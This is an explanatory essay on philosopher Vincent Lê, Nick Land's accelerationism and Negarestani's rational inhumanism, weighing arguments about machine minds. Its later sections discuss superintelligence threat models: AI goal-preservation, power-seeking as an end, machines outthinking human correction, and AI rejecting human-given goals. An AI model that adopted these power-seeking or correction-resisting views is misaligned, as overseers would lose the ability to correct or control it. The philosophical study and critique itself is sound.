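# Vincent Lê on the inhuman, machine intelligence and humanity's successors

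## Who is Vincent Lê, and what does "the inhuman" mean in his work?

Vincent Lê is a Melbourne philosopher who writes about artificial intelligence and the British philosopher Nick Land. He often criticises anthropomorphism, by which he means describing reality or intelligence as if it had to resemble human beings. He argues that philosophers and people who theorise about thinking machines take the human mind as their model and then mistake that model for intelligence as such. In his work, "the inhuman" refers to what the model leaves out, which is sometimes a universe that carries on without people and sometimes a mind that works in ways people could not follow.

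Much of this vocabulary comes from Land, who was born in 1962 and lectured at the University of Warwick until 1998. In 1995 he and the theorist Sadie Plant set up the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit there, a small collective interested in philosophy, fiction, cyberculture and the occult. He later moved to Shanghai and became a leading writer of the anti-democratic "neoreactionary" right. He is best known for accelerationism, which in his version is the view that capitalism's technological growth should continue even though it ends humanity. The critic Benjamin Noys coined the word in 2010 as a criticism, but Land later accepted it.

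### Career and writings

Lê, who signed his earlier papers "Le", took his first degree in Adelaide. In 2018, while a postgraduate at Deakin University working on a thesis about Augustine, he published *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science?*, which compares Land with Ray Brassier. Brassier, a former student of Land's who co-edited his collected writings, is a philosopher of nihilism who looks to science, and to its forecast of eventual extinction, for the lesson Land sought in politics. *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019), a long review article, contrasts Land with Reza Negarestani, an Iranian philosopher who began under Land's influence and now holds that minds need a community of speakers who give one another reasons. Both papers are about philosophers who learned from Land and later moved away from his views.

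According to The New Centre's biography, Lê has also held a research post at The Terraforming, a think tank at Moscow's Strelka Institute, and taught at several Melbourne universities. He finished a doctorate at Monash University in 2024. His thesis, *Artificial Will*, uses Nietzsche to examine whether an artificial general intelligence (a machine with at least the general range of human intellectual abilities) would pursue the goals that theorists expect of it.

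Lê's book on Land, *Unknown Lands* (2025), came out with Index Press, a small publisher he helped found. Cameron Hurst's *Land Down Under* (2026) calls it the first book-length appraisal of Land's ideas and reports that Lê wrote most of it in 2017 and 2018. Most of the book is therefore older than his doctorate, despite the 2025 publication date. In June 2026 the magazine Aeon published Lê's essay *The No-Human Future* (2026), which explains Land to general readers and distinguishes him from the terrorists and technology investors who now use the word "accelerationism". Lê's shorter pieces include *What AI Wants*, an essay on machine desire, and *A Conversation with Nick Land*, a two-part interview.

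### Whose claim is it?

Lê is easy to misquote because he spends long stretches explaining other people's views as if he held them. The 2018 paper spends several pages explaining why Land thinks a philosopher ought to speed up capitalism until it produces machines that replace humanity. In the conclusion, Lê gives his own view at the time, which is close to the opposite: people must fight capitalism politically, if only to free science from its service to profit.

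In the 2019 article, Lê draws ten objections to Land from Negarestani's work, answers them with arguments from Land's writing on bitcoin, and judges the answers convincing. This does not mean that Lê agrees with Land about capitalism, since Lê says in a footnote that a different critique of Land's theory of capitalism would succeed.

His own position may also have changed. In the outline of his 2022 course *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes in his own voice that capitalism is already an artificial superintelligence, and that it took shape in Dutch and English farming and industry between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. The outline contains no call to fight capitalism, although someone could hold this view and still want to fight it.

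### Appearances and things in themselves

Land's argument starts from Immanuel Kant's distinction between phenomena and noumena. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant argued that the mind contributes a framework to experience, so experience is not a plain copy of the world. The mind arranges what it receives in space and time, and thinks about the result with basic concepts such as cause and substance. People know how things appear to creatures with this framework, and Kant called these appearances phenomena. Nobody can know how things are in themselves, apart from the framework. Kant called a thing considered in that way a noumenon.

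Anyone can time a falling stone, predict where it will land and say what made it drop. Kant counts all of this as real knowledge, but he thinks place, time and cause belong to the form that human experience takes. No experiment could show whether the stone in itself has anything corresponding to them, since the experiment would only be more experience. The noumenon therefore marks the limit of human knowledge without describing what lies beyond it.

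### Land's argument, from death to superintelligence

Land, as Lê reconstructs him, thinks Kant drew this line but then made what lay beyond it part of a human scheme. Kant defines the noumenon by its relation to us, as whatever our concepts fail to reach. Land objects that something truly foreign cannot have a fixed place in a human scheme, and that labelling it "what we cannot know" gives it one. This is his basis for the first premise, that thinking about reality reduces it to human terms.

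Lê describes the Kantian legacy as the belief that what we know of reality exhausts it "without remainder". This is a strange charge against Kant, who kept the noumenon as just such a remainder. It better fits some of his successors, especially Hegel. Land's complaint against Kant himself is narrower and fairer. He objects that the noumenon is only an idea in Kant's system and never affects anyone.

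In Land's argument, death takes the place that the noumenon had in Kant's. If every thought about reality domesticates it, then contact with reality is possible only where thinking stops, and everyone's thinking stops at death. Land then gives philosophers credit only so far as they admit that thought, including their own, will stop while the world goes on. Lê calls death the "transcendental" condition of this critique, borrowing Kant's term for what makes something possible, because death makes possible a view of reality that does not put people at its centre.

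Death is good evidence that the world does not depend on anyone's thinking about it, but it is no evidence that the world is chaotic and destructive, which Land also believes, or that human concepts get things wrong while people are alive to use them. In a 2010 talk that Lê discusses, Brassier made the related objection that if thought only ever misrepresents matter, Land cannot tell us what matter is like.

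The next question is who or what is to carry out the critique in practice. In *Unknown Lands: Introduction to Nick Land's Accelerationist Philosophy* (2019), a course outline that shares its main title with the book, Lê separates a "young Land" of 1988 to 1992 from a "mature Land" who begins in 1993. The young Land thought Kant and Western capitalism both kept what is foreign at a managed distance, Kant with the noumenon and capitalism with the third-world labour it depends on. He put his hopes in revolt, which he thought would close that distance.

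From 1993 Land assigned this role to capitalism itself. He took the idea from *Anti-Oedipus*, in which the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari describe how societies assign people and things to settled roles and how capitalism loosens those roles. The serf becomes a worker who can sell labour to anyone, and money makes any good exchangeable for any other. They called this loosening "deterritorialisation" and thought capitalism could never complete it, because production still needs families and states to hold society together, and a complete dissolution would amount to collapse and death. Land dropped the qualification about families and states, and he welcomed the death that complete dissolution would mean.

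The first change is the weak point in the argument. Lê says that Land ignores the qualification, not that he refutes it. If capitalism keeps rebuilding families, laws and borders, it is unlikely to dissolve humanity altogether.

Land's answer, in effect, was technology. The mathematician I. J. Good and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had warned that machines able to improve themselves might quickly surpass their makers. Land accepted the forecast but did not treat it as a warning. He thought people could not conceive how a superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond the human level, would think, just as they cannot conceive being dead. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he wrote. In his view, capitalism's competition for better technology was leading to superintelligence anyway, so capitalism could play the role death had played in the earlier argument and confront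 human thought with something it cannot get past.

Unlike a corpse, however, a superintelligence thinks. In Lê's reconstruction of Land, machines free of human self-regard will at last be able to "think the real". This is hard to reconcile with where Land began. If all thinking reduces reality to the thinker's own terms, a machine will reduce it to machine terms and be no better placed than Kant. If only human thinking has this fault, then death was never the only way out, because a better thinker would have done. Land seems to need the first premise for his argument about death and the second for his argument about AI. Human intelligence may still be one limited kind among others, and a stronger kind would make its limits plain. Lê's later work on AI depends only on this more modest claim.

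### One aim behind the reversals

Lê argues that Land has pursued the same aim by different means, even though he wanted an insurrection against capitalism around 1990 and by 2012 wanted companies to own and run states. According to both the 2019 course outline and the Aeon essay, that aim was to criticise anthropomorphism by confronting people with their own death. Land looked to art, feminist revolt, capitalism and AI in turn as ways to do this.

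The chronology gives this some support. Land had re-evaluated capitalism by 1993, five years before he left Warwick, and Lê finds him doing so in the same texts in which he takes up AI. He was already reasoning his way towards his later politics, though it is tempting to explain them by his departure and the fact that he suffered some kind of breakdown in those years.

Land's neoreactionary writings are harder to fit into a single critique of human self-importance. In "The Dark Enlightenment" (2012), Land complains that elected politicians must please voters every few years, so they spend on present comforts instead of new technology. He argues that a company that owned its state outright could plan further ahead. Lê notes that Land also derides white nationalism there and treats racial quarrels as trivial next to the arrival of an artificially intelligent species. These views are consistent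 with the critique. But Hurst describes Land's feed on X in 2026 as full of crime statistics about race and immigration, along with antisemitic theories, and it is hard to see what those contribute to it. In 2018, Lê himself found "deeply narcissistic tendencies" in Land's pro-capitalist politics. Lê's thesis is most convincing for the philosophy Land wrote up to the late 1990s, which is also the period Lê's course covers.

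### Antihumanism, rational inhumanism and posthumanism

Antihumanism, which here mainly means Land's version, is the view that human reason and values have no privileged place, and that something could surpass or destroy them without cosmic loss. Land once compared brains to medieval villages, cramped places where engineering happened to begin. He sees no reason why thought should suffer by leaving the brain, since nobody thinks engineering suffered by leaving the village.

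Negarestani's rational inhumanism instead places the inhuman inside human beings, as "the power of revision", a position he sets out in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a polemic in the journal TripleAmpersand. Slavery is an example. People once defended it by claiming that some human beings are slaves by nature. Others argued against them, and the accepted idea of what a human being is had to change. This happened without anything from outside wiping out humanity or anyone having to give up on reason. Michel Foucault imagined "man" vanishing like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. Negarestani uses a similar image but points out that sand can be drawn on again. He argues that antihumanists share the traditional humanist's mistake of treating human nature as a finished portrait, and that the two disagree only about whether to revere it or smash it.

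"Posthumanism" is a much looser word for attempts to move people out of the centre of the picture. Some are very mild. Hurst mentions academics in Melbourne who went "land-swimming" on trams in response to the world's overlapping crises, and calls this "cosy". A person can want humans to be less vain without wanting fewer of them, though some critics think one can lead to the other. *Like a Face Drawn in the Sand at the Edge of the Sea*, an article in the journal Historical Materialism, has a subtitle about posthumanism's "antihumanist trajectory".

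Lê's use of "inhuman" is closer to Land's than to Negarestani's. The 2022 course outline uses the phrase "inhuman will", which he looks for in machines and economies as well as in people. From this perspective, Negarestani's position looks like a return to anthropomorphism, because it makes a human practice, the exchange of reasons, a condition of having a mind. Lê presented this objection in 2019 as part of Land's reply, but by his 2024 doctorate he was making it himself.

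## Does intelligence need language and a community?

Negarestani argues in *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) that nothing counts as a mind unless it belongs to a group whose members talk to one another and hold one another to rules. He takes the social part of this idea from Hegel, who used *Geist* (mind or spirit) for something people have together, and the part about language from two American philosophers, Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. Sellars used the phrase "space of reasons" for the practice in which people justify, challenge and revise claims, rather than merely being caused to make them. Lê calls philosophers who explain the mind through this practice neorationalists.

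Negarestani accepts that much of nature behaves intelligently. In *Reengineering Philosophy*, a conversation from the book's launch in November 2018, he told his editor, Robin Mackay, that problem solving is common in nature and that algorithms can reproduce a good deal of it. But he reserves the word "intelligence" for something that can also ask what its abilities are for and change itself in light of the answer.

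### The automaton K

His main argument, which Lê follows closely in *Spirit in the Crypt*, is a thought experiment about what engineers would have to add to a simple robot to build an artificial general intelligence. The robot, K, starts with sensors, a memory and a few built-in goals, such as keeping itself intact.

Negarestani borrows a scene from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A monkey comes out from behind a bush, approaches a black monolith and makes a noise. K has no concept of a monkey or a monolith, so it registers only a fuzzy grey patch moving towards a black one, and then a sound. Even to do this, K has to place the patches in space and remember its impressions in order, and it can use those impressions to anticipate what comes next. But K cannot yet distinguish how things seem from how they are.

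Negarestani then gives K a device for making sounds and puts it with two robots, S and M, that already speak. At first their speech is only noise to K. It learns to match one sound to one situation, such as the grey patch having moved behind the black one. K now labels its own impression with a sound that S and M also use, so they can contradict K. If K reports that the grey thing has gone while S, on the far side of the monolith, reports that it is there, K can make sense of both reports only by treating its impression as one view of something that exists apart from it. In Negarestani's account, this is how K gets the idea of an objective world, and of itself as one observer among several.

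K still needs more than labels. An animal can give an alarm call when it sees a predator, but the others cannot learn from the call what kind of predator it is or exactly where it is. K therefore has to break its noises into units that mean nothing alone but that it can combine to report that the grey thing "was there" and "is now next to the monolith". K also has to understand its words, which for Brandom means knowing which inferences they permit. Anyone who calls a thing red may also call it coloured, but may not call it green. If S objects that the red has blue mixed into it, K must say "purple" instead and draw different conclusions. K has a mind once it can take part in exchanges like this.

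S and M can talk from the start, which is an obvious gap in the story. Negarestani admits to "a sleight of hand" in the book's sixth chapter, *This I, or We or It, the Thing, Which Speaks*, part of which his publisher Urbanomic has put online. He set out to explain how general intelligence comes about, but gave K two teachers who already had it. He says that replacing them with human teachers would still hide the question of where language came from. His answer is a group of robots whose noises gradually settle into a small stock of shared sounds.

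A second gap, which is harder to close, is that the thought experiment describes one way for a machine to get from sensation to judgement, but Negarestani concludes that every mind needs what K acquired in this way. K could have found the monkey by rolling round the monolith to look. Negarestani would presumably reply that K would then only have corrected an expectation, as a cat does when a mouse reappears, whereas K can get a judgement wrong by a standard it recognises. That is a real difference, but a machine on its own might be able to keep such a standard, for example by recording its predictions and dropping the methods that produced bad ones. Negarestani also uses "intelligence" so narrowly that he can class any wordless success as mere behaviour, which makes his thesis too easy to protect.

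### Who is the anthropomorphist?

Lê finds ten objections to Land in the book, although Negarestani never names him. Four concern goals, capitalism and extinction. The other six mostly concern what a mind is, starting with the claim that it needs language and society.

One of these turns the charge of anthropomorphism back on Land. Its background is Negarestani's essay *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* (2014), on what people take on when they commit themselves to being human. Negarestani argues that any commitment has unforeseen consequences, and that when these conflict with other commitments, reason requires people to change something. He expects the changes to go so far that one could ask whether "human" is still a useful word for the result. He adds that the agent making them need not be an individual, or even biological.

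Negarestani thinks the antihumanist's fixed picture of human nature leads to bad theories of AI. In *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, a talk on the same themes, he warns that people who dismiss reason as a merely human concern lose the means to notice which of their other assumptions are merely human, and then build those assumptions into their picture of the machine. In the book, his example is a superintelligence that plots and makes threats. Plotting takes self-knowledge, which theorists tend to assume the machine has without explaining how.

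Lê replies that Land can accept all this about people. They revise themselves through language and society, but other systems may still do it better. This is a good answer to the charge that Land thinks human nature is fixed, but it does not address the warning about hidden assumptions. Negarestani told Mackay that by separating intelligence from anyone who reasons, Land risks seeing nature itself as intelligent or even designed.

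Negarestani also attacks what he calls the "greedy sceptic", who claims that nobody can know anything but still presents an elaborate theory of how things are. If power or biology corrupts all reasoning, it also corrupts the reasoning behind that claim. Lê answers that Land denied only that reason is the sole or best form of intelligence, not that it can find things out. This answer works for Land's position in 2018, but it gives up much of his earlier position, which held that all thinking reduces reality to human terms. Negarestani's objection is strong against that earlier view.

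Negarestani's objection about time is aimed at Land's description of time as something that abolishes everything, humanity included. He draws on the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who explained why disorder increases. The molecules of a gas can be mixed up in vastly more ways than they can be sorted, so a sorted gas will almost certainly become mixed. Boltzmann came to see that this counting argument gives equal reason to expect more disorder in the past, which leaves the puzzle of why the past was so orderly. He suggested that living things call one direction in time "the future" much as people on Earth call one direction "down". If he was right, anyone who thinks of time as sweeping humanity away has mistaken a feature of human experience for a feature of the universe.

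Lê says that Land can believe time will replace people without believing that their nature is fixed. This is true, but it does not answer Boltzmann's point. Land's use of Bitcoin as his model of time also doesn't help his case. Bitcoin adds one batch of transactions after another in an order meant to be irreversible, and Bowden (2018), in *Forking in Time*, a study of blockchains and politics, observes that this kind of succession is based on how humans perceive time. Negarestani has the stronger argument on this objection.

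### What Bitcoin can settle

Most of the replies to Negarestani depend on Bitcoin, a digital currency launched in 2009. Land began serialising *Crypto-Current*, his book about it, on his blog at Halloween 2018.

Digital money is easy to copy, so a cheat could spend the same coin twice. Banks prevent this by keeping the accounts. Bitcoin instead has computers across a network keep copies of the full record, called the blockchain. Some of them, called miners, compete to add the next block of transactions. A miner combines the block's data with a trial number and runs the result through a scrambling formula, trying new numbers until the output begins with a required number of zeros. Finding a number that works takes a huge number of attempts, but anyone can check it immediately. The winner receives new bitcoins. If two versions of the record appear, the network follows the longer one, so a forger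 who changed one block would have to redo the work on every later block as well.

Bitcoin settles whether a payment is genuine without relying on anyone's opinion, which Land, in *Crypto-Current, An Introduction to Bitcoin and Philosophy*, calls "an operational truth procedure". Lê illustrates the point with a standard puzzle in computer science, in which generals must agree on a plan although some of their messengers may be traitors. Bitcoin attaches proof of substantial computing work to each message, so a general can check the message without trusting whoever brought it. Lê concludes that exchanging reasons is only one intelligent system among others, and not the best. In his view, Negarestani is therefore the one who mistakes one local kind of mind for every possible kind.

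But Bitcoin settles very little. People can use the blockchain to check that a coin hasn't already been spent on that ledger, but not whether the buyer stole it or the seller sent the goods. Lê also explains Land's idea in Kant's terms, with the blockchain as the noumenon and counterfeit coins as appearances. This is an odd fit, because nobody can know Kant's noumenon, while Land stresses that anyone can inspect the ledger.

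People also make the rules. Bowden distinguishes enforcing rules, which a blockchain does impartially, from making them, which in Bitcoin's case is mostly done by a close-knit group of developers who talk at conferences and online. In 2017 Bitcoin's users could not agree on how to speed up transactions. On 1 August some of them copied the whole record and continued it under different rules as Bitcoin Cash, and everyone who held bitcoin received one unit of the new currency for each bitcoin they had. Both ledgers were valid by their own rules, so people could not tell from the ledgers which one they ought to support. Bowden describes the choice as a financial one, and Land could say that money decided it rather than argument. But people weigh reasons, even if badly, when they decide where to put their money.

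Even if the verdicts were perfect and covered far more than payments, they would still be weak evidence of intelligence. A lock separates the right key from the wrong one without debate, and nobody thinks it rivals human thought.

### Neural networks and machine-checked proofs

Lê's better example is connectionism, the approach to AI in which many simple linked units produce complex behaviour without anyone writing rules for it. He takes from Land the idea that a machine might improve itself this way without giving or asking for reasons.

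Lê gives a related answer to Negarestani's objection about induction, which is reasoning from observed patterns to unobserved cases. Negarestani aims this objection at the AI theorists Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thinks model superintelligence as an ideal predictor. The philosopher David Hume showed that past regularities cannot guarantee future ones. Negarestani adds that a predictor must also rely on its record of the past, and that choosing the simplest theory does not ensure that the theory is true, since a false theory can be simpler than the true one. He concludes that general intelligence must combine several methods. Lê agrees, but replies that if many methods can be combined in many ways, some combinations may not involve language. He could have added that Hume's problem applies to people too, and they are intelligent without having solved it.

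Connectionism does not refute Negarestani, because he was not defending written-out rules. In 2014 he called his idea of general intelligence "nonsymbolic", and he told Mackay that statistical methods could capture conceptual thought if they worked at several levels. To refute him, Lê would need a network that became generally intelligent without any shared language. Some programs have learned chess by playing against themselves, with no human text, but chess requires far less than general intelligence.

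Language models, which became prominent after Lê's article, give each side some support. Sande and Troha, in *Inhuman Vectors*, explain the basic idea through an older technique, in which a program represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words with similar meanings end up with similar numbers, and the program can even add and subtract meanings. Current models are more complicated, but Sande and Troha believe that what happens inside them amounts to real moves in the space of reasons. Lê can point out that no programmer wrote the rules of inference and that these models did not grow up in conversation as K did, while Negarestani can point out that they learned from text written by people talking to one another.

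The strength of Negarestani's point depends on a distinction he draws himself. He told Mackay that natural processes condition human thought without constituting it, so explaining how reason evolved does not settle what reason is. By the same reasoning, even if a model needed human language to learn, it may not need a community to think.

Machine-checked mathematics is a harder test of both philosophers' views. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

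This is much closer to what Land wanted from Bitcoin. A machine checked a claim about numbers, not just about its own ledger, and no group of people could have debated 17 million lines. But people designed Lean's rules of inference, Claude learned from human writing, and somebody still has to judge whether the statement in Lean means what Riemann meant. The proof supports Negarestani's claim that reasoning needs shared standards for what follows from what. It gives less support to his claim about community, because once those standards existed, one mathematician, a model and a checking program could do most of the remaining work.

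### Negarestani's attack of 2025

In December 2025 Negarestani returned to the dispute in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy*, a talk he wrote after being asked to restate "The Labor of the Inhuman" in opposition to Land. Almost all of it criticises Land and his admirers, but one paragraph criticises Lê's 2019 article by name.

Negarestani's main argument is that winning does not make a thing right. He borrows a point from the philosophy of biology: a trait can spread because it happens to accompany a useful one, so its survival does not show that selection favoured it. Similarly, a market price reflects who had power and what was scarce, but does not show whether the outcome was justified. In the paragraph on Lê, Negarestani accuses him of replacing standards of judgement with a mechanism, declaring the mechanism beyond criticism and then treating objections as interference.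 Elsewhere in the talk, he attacks the phrase "only time will tell", which is also the last sentence of Lê's article. He argues that anyone who says it is offering a reason while pretending that reasons are obsolete.

Some of this criticism is fair. Lê quotes, with apparent approval, Land's claim that there can be no compelling philosophical reason to believe a criticism of Bitcoin. Bitcoin's 2017 split also supports Negarestani, since nothing in either ledger could justify its rules. But Negarestani does not discuss Lê's two main examples, Bitcoin and neural networks.

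On the central question, Negarestani mostly repeats the claim in dispute: "Intelligence that cannot be rendered intelligible is not intelligence." He explains this as a demand that anything with authority over people should remain open to challenge and correction. That is a good reason to keep a machine nobody understands out of power, but not to think it unintelligent, since it might outthink everyone trying to correct it.

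## Would a superintelligence keep the goals people give it?

If a machine could outthink everyone trying to correct it, people would need to know what its goals were and whether it would keep them. Much of the debate about this goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because intelligence and final goals can vary independently, like positions along the perpendicular axes of a graph. A superintelligence's only final goal could therefore be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips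 as possible.

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence might see that its goal was pointless and still not want anything else. He cites Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire, but his argument doesn't rely on it. Even if the machine's beliefs could motivate it, a strong enough desire for paperclips could outweigh that motivation. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. Parfit thinks the man is irrational, but Bostrom takes no side because the man could be an excellent planner either way.

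Bostrom's other main claim is that some subgoals are useful for very different final goals. A machine whose goal is to calculate pi and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both do better if they kept running, improved their own thinking and got more resources. He calls this instrumental convergence and allows for exceptions. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. Bostrom is most confident that a machine would try to improve its thinking when it has an open-ended goal and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

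One of these subgoals, protecting the original goal from change, matters a great deal for Lê's argument. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can work out that it will make fewer if it drops that goal, so it has a reason to keep it. There are exceptions here too. A machine might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others would trade with it. People also knowingly change what they value, as when someone decides to have a child and expects to come to love it for its own sake.

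### Negarestani's reassurance

Lê calls Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their allies "orthogonalists", and he has taught courses that compare them with the neorationalists. In the outline of *Reason Strikes Back* (2024), a course at the Melbourne School of Continental Philosophy, he explains that Negarestani rejects Bostrom's picture of a single agent with one permanent goal. Negarestani thinks a general intelligence has to belong to a community of reasoners, so it could question its goals and change them when others gave it good reasons.

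Negarestani concludes that people need not fear a malevolent AGI. In his 2019 article, Lê quotes Negarestani's claim that such a machine's ideals would "necessarily be susceptible to the self-correcting propensities of reason". Moynihan, in *The Child is the Parent of the Geist*, a sympathetic article on Negarestani's book, likewise describes AGI as a task to take up rather than a doom to wait for.

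This offers only limited reassurance, because a machine that can revise its goals can revise them away from human welfare as well as towards it, and two parties that both listen to reasons can still go to war. Negarestani's argument also applies only to machines that meet his standard for a mind. *A Darkness unto Itself*, a 2026 article in TripleAmpersand, keeps that standard as a definition of rational agency but drops the expectation that current AI will develop as the book described. According to the article, today's systems can become more capable of acting without becoming reasoners in Negarestani's sense. Nobody could argue such a system out of a bad goal, and failing to count as a mind would not make it less dangerous.

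### Land's will-to-think

Land thinks that a superintelligence would neither keep the goal people gave it nor settle on a new one by discussion. He calls his alternative the will-to-think. As Lê presents it in 2019, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who pursues a goal must also pursue the means to it.
2. Intelligence is a means to every goal, because anyone who pursues a goal unintelligently will fail.
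3. So anyone who pursues any goal also pursues intelligence.
4. Therefore intelligence is what every agent really wants, and its particular goals are only ways of pursuing it.

Land writes that "to will the end—whatever the end—is to will the means, automatically." Lê adds that a fully self-aware AGI would recognise this about itself and devote itself entirely to becoming more intelligent, reasoning that its makers had really wanted this.

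Lê uses the argument to answer three of Negarestani's objections. One is that Land confuses causes with norms, treating what happens in nature as a guide to what anyone ought to do. Lê replies that Land knows people can choose and change their goals, and that Land claims only that every such choice involves pursuing intelligence. This reply shows that Land doesn't think nature dictates all our goals, but it doesn't explain why needing intelligence should give anyone a reason to want it for its own sake, which is where Negarestani's objection is strongest.

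Negarestani also complains that theorists of superintelligence take the machine's self-knowledge for granted. Lê answers that Land's superintelligence is not the same as Bostrom's, and points again to neural networks, which might improve themselves without any conversation. But Land's machine must also realise that its assigned goal was only ever a means, and for that it needs the self-knowledge Negarestani is asking about.

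The remaining objection is that self-organising systems are not really intelligent because they do not set their own norms. Lê points out that reasoners don't set all of theirs either, since they cannot choose a goal for which intelligence would be useless. That is fair, apart from odd cases like the sea squirt, but it doesn't show that a market or a payment network can choose a norm.

Land had made a similar argument years earlier on his blog, which Pollack quotes at length in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. Land asserts that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's "basic AI drives", which are close to Bostrom's convergent subgoals, "exhaust the domain of real purposes". His evidence is that every final goal nature has produced began as a means to something else and outgrew that role. Pollack finds this plausible but draws the opposite conclusion, that if nature contains no higher purpose, people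 are free to choose whatever goals they like, including human ones.

Land's evidence also seems to count against his conclusion. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped parents pass on their genes, but adoptive parents feel it too. In the outline of his 2022 course, Lê finds a similar pattern in Freud, who described how people come to pursue the means to sexual reproduction as ends in themselves. Means do become ends, but they have become many different ends, and hardly any of these is intelligence.

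### Lê's thesis on Nietzsche

In his doctoral thesis, *Artificial Will*, Lê makes a related argument using Nietzsche instead of Land. He summarises its four chapters in *Dr Vincent Le*, a profile published by ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. He argues there that Bostrom and Negarestani, despite their differences, both model AGI on human capacities, values and ends. He traces this to their shared belief that no fact about intelligence settles what an intelligent being should want. If intelligence has no goals of its own, someone has to supply them. Bostrom assigns this task to human programmers, and Negarestani to AGIs that reason much as humans do.

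Lê bases his alternative on Nietzsche's "will to power". He takes "power" to mean the intelligence, creativity and resources that an agent must pursue whatever its goal, a reading he calls a creative reconstruction. He concludes that power is every agent's most fundamental goal. An AGI might therefore pursue power as an end in itself, rejecting both the goals Bostrom thinks people could give it and the goals Negarestani thinks it would choose. In the last chapter, Lê uses Nietzsche's writings on Greek contests, experimental science and natural selection to suggest how agents might gain power by competing.

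The charge of anthropomorphism is hard to sustain against Bostrom. He opens his paper with a warning against it, and remarks that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill have very similar minds compared with the full range of possible minds. A machine whose final goal is to count sand is also not modelled on a human. He adds that his thesis is about which minds are possible, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be difficult. Lê's complaint makes more sense as an objection to giving humans a higher status than machines. In 2019 he called it "anthropocentric hubris" to suppose that people can choose their own norms while a superintelligence stays enslaved to the ones it was programmed with.

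Others have made the same criticism of predictions like Lê's. *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?*, a peer-reviewed article, argues that people who expect AGIs to seek power tend to assume that these machines will represent how the world works much as humans do. Without that assumption, the article argues, it is unclear what AGIs would pursue. Lê's examples of power come mostly from living things and human contests, so the criticism partly applies to him too.

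Lê states his conclusion more strongly in some texts than in others. In his essay *What AI Wants*, he writes that any sufficiently advanced intelligence "would surely recognize" its assigned goals as means to power. In a book chapter that shares the thesis's main title, he says that every intelligent system has these drives built in. But the thesis abstract only "raises the possibility" that more fundamental drives would override human ends, and in a 2025 seminar at Deakin he said only that an AGI "might" reject them.

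The orthogonality thesis allows for a machine that wants power for its own sake, since power is a possible final goal alongside sand and paperclips. If Lê means only that an AGI might want power in this way, Bostrom can agree with him. To refute Bostrom, Lê needs the stronger claim that any sufficiently advanced intelligence would come to want it, and that claim depends on the step from needing power to wanting it above everything else.

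### From needing intelligence to wanting it

A made-up example helps to test this step. Suppose a machine runs for ten periods and starts with a capacity of 1. In each period it can either double its capacity or make as many paperclips as its capacity allows. If it makes clips in every period, it makes ten. If it doubles its capacity in the first five periods, it can make 32 clips in each of the other five, or 160 in all. The most it can make is 512, either by doubling eight times and making 256 clips in each of the last two periods, or by doubling nine times and making all 512 in the last period. If it doubles in all ten periods, its capacity reaches 1,024 but it makes no clips.

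A machine that wants only clips can therefore spend the first nine of ten periods doing what a pure self-improver would do. An observer couldn't tell the two apart until the last period, when the clip-maker makes 512 clips and the self-improver doubles its capacity again. The clip-maker fits Land's premises, since it needs capacity and pursues it almost all the time, but not his conclusion, because it gives up a further doubling to make clips. Negarestani makes the same objection in his 2025 TripleAmpersand polemic, using the example of a writer who needs oxygen to write but doesn't really want oxygen instead of writing.

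Lê offers something like a reply in *What AI Wants*. He divides Bostrom's subgoals into two groups, following the early psychoanalyst Sabina Spielrein, who distinguished a drive to preserve oneself from a drive to create something new, even to one's own detriment. Lê groups protecting an assigned goal with self-preservation and treats both as secondary to power. But the clip-maker can protect its goal without any attachment to itself. It does so because a machine with a different goal would make fewer clips, and it would let a better clip-maker replace it.

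The illustration supports Land better if the machine doesn't know when its last period will be. If it has a 10 per cent chance of breaking down after each period, waiting one more period to make clips doubles its capacity but leaves a 90 per cent chance that it survives to use it. Waiting therefore multiplies the number of clips it can expect by 1.8. The same calculation applies in every later period, so a machine that always followed it would behave like a pure self-improver until it broke down, without ever making a clip. But it would have failed by its own standard, and a clever machine could avoid this by fixing a date to start. Physical limits would presumably also stop the doubling eventually.

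### Reflection and competition

Land has another argument, which does not depend on means and ends. He imagines Gandhi with a pill that would make him vastly more intelligent but might also change his values, in ways he could not foresee without taking it. Land thinks that refusing the pill means putting some fixed value above thought, and that nobody can defend this choice by reasoning without accepting thought as the final authority. I don't think the dilemma is as sharp as Land makes it, because Gandhi could look for a smaller or safer improvement, or think for longer before deciding. He could also trust his reasoning completely and still conclude that some things matter more than becoming more intelligent.

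Land and Lê's best reply would be that competition favors machines that keep growing. In the 2019 article Lê says that an agent that failed to cultivate its intelligence would probably be "selected out of existence", and the last chapter of his thesis is about power gained through contests. If a thousand machines with different goals competed for the same electricity and chips, those that stopped to make paperclips would fall behind those that kept growing, and the growers would make more copies of themselves. Eventually most of the surviving machines might want growth for its own sake, even if no machine had ever changed its goals. Such competition wouldn't repair the will-to-think argument, but it would bring about much of what Land predicts.

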